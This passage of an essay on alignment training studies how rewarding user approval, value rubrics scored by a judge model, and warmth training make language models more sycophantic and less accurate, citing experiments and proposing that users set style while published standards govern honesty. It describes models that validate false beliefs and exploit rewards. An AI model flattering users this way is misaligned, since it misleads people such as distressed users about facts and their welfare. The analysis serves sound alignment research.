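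A late-night conversation with months of notes about Ruth is probably unlike most conversations in alignment training. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, safety data that lacked notes about dependent users barely protected those users. A company would need to test its model in conversations like Ruth's before assuming that the constitution influences the model's behavior in them.

Engineers could also look at the values a model expresses in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analyses 300,000 conversations and places the values in Claude's answers along four axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigor. If a model shifted toward warmth after training on user feedback, engineers would have a reason to check whether it had become less honest, though the shift alone wouldn't prove that it had.

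Written values also can't cancel out a reward that conflicts with them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training encouraged this. They say developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution. If a company trained its model to care about users and then rewarded it for every thumbs-up, the rewards could undo some of the earlier training.

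### When another model does the judging

A company can base the reward directly on a written value by having another model score answers against it. That model needs a rubric, a list of what to reward and what to mark down, and the rubric's wording can lead the model to reward flattery again.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasized it and another that prioritized its opposite. The researchers didn't mention sycophancy in their request, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers to users that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favored avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

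The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on each rubric. After 1,000 training steps, models wrongly agreed with users 39.88% of the time on average if they were trained to emphasize a value, and 36.93% if they were trained on the opposite. This difference grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, and was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at almost 6 points.

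A judge with no particular value to promote produced a rate of 37.89%. Compared with this ordinary training, emphasizing these values raised the rate by about 2 points, and suppressing them lowered it by about 1.

The team had chosen the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When it picked 20 at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach flattery, but not how often companies make this mistake.

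A better rubric would describe what supporting someone involves when they are wrong. It might reward an answer that takes Ruth's exhaustion seriously and also mentions the two months' rent, and mark down an answer that does only one. Replacing "supportiveness" with "care" wouldn't be enough, since a judge could just as easily interpret that as validation too.

### Warmth can reduce honesty

Training can increase flattery without using any reward. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 exchanges from real conversations with AI models and rewrote the models' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, without using any ratings.

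They then asked factual and medical questions, including some designed to invite common misconceptions or conspiracy theories. The warmer models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the difference was 11 points. When users said they were sad, it was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without personal remarks.

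Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often, so they hadn't simply become worse at everything. The team also trained two models on colder versions of the same replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely reduced the effect.

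Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship. Models may have learned from human writing that warmth and tactful inaccuracy go together, so that training on one brings out the other. Similarly, in the four-week trial led by Kirk, models became more sycophantic as the researchers made them more relationship-seeking.

These models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at combining warmth with honesty. A warm answer doesn't have to be false, and examples of people disagreeing kindly might teach a model to do the same. But a company that stopped using thumbs-up ratings and simply made its model friendlier could still make it less honest.

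### What users could decide

Together these remedies suggest letting Ruth choose how the model talks to her and what she wants help with, and having her report harm when she notices it. Her approval wouldn't determine whether the model was honest or gave weight to her welfare.

| What has to be decided | Who decides | What the company does with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Length, formality, humor | Each user | Adapts that user's answers |
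| What she wants help with | Each user | Follows her stated goals, within its limits |
| Whether an answer did harm | Staff or outside reviewers, using users' reports | Investigates, then corrects the training if needed |
| Honesty and concern for users' welfare | Whoever writes the model's standards | Uses it as evidence about how well the standards work |

A thumbs-down would still be useful under this arrangement. If many people disliked answers about money, researchers could read a sample, with permission, and find out whether the model was being tactless, getting its facts wrong or telling people something true that they didn't want to hear. The first two would call for a change, but training directly on the ratings would penalize all three in the same way.

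Style and values aren't as separate as the table makes them look. Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed two ordinary models to be warm, without training them further. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with training, but when users stated false beliefs, errors rose by as much as 14 points in one model and 12 in the other. If Ruth turned up a warmth setting, she might therefore get less accurate advice, which she hadn't asked for. A company that offers such a setting should test the model's honesty at every level of warmth, including with users who are sad and mistaken.

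Goals can blur the boundary too. Ruth might say her goal is to feel better tonight, or ask the model never to mention money again. The model could respect the first by listening before it advises. The second is harder, because avoiding the subject would be considerate on an ordinary evening but could leave her unable to pay the rent if she decides to resign that night.

### Who writes the standards?

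The obvious objection is that this gives companies control over the values that matter most. Companies have a financial interest in people coming back, and one could define welfare in a way that suits its business. A sincere company might also get the definition wrong, or write standards that suit some cultures much better than others.

Training on users' reactions doesn't avoid this, because companies also decide which reactions count and how much. Users had no say when Meta raised the weight on hearts from 0.1 to 0.3. A published standard is at least easier to criticize than a number inside a training run. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI currently writes both the rules and the tests, so tests like these would be more convincing if people outside the company could choose the cases.

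Outsiders could also limit what a company can write. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This would give critics a standard that the company didn't invent. It would help most with broad questions such as privacy or discrimination, and much less with whether a model should bring up the rent again after Ruth has asked it to stop.

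Users could influence the standards by arguing about them. Guo and Wolfe say that OpenAI revises the Spec as it collects feedback from the community. Ruth could write in to complain that the model lectures people who are already frightened about money, and the company could change how the model raises the subject but not how often. She couldn't explain that difference with a thumbs-down. But the company would still decide whether to listen to her, and it has less reason to listen if she keeps using the model regardless.
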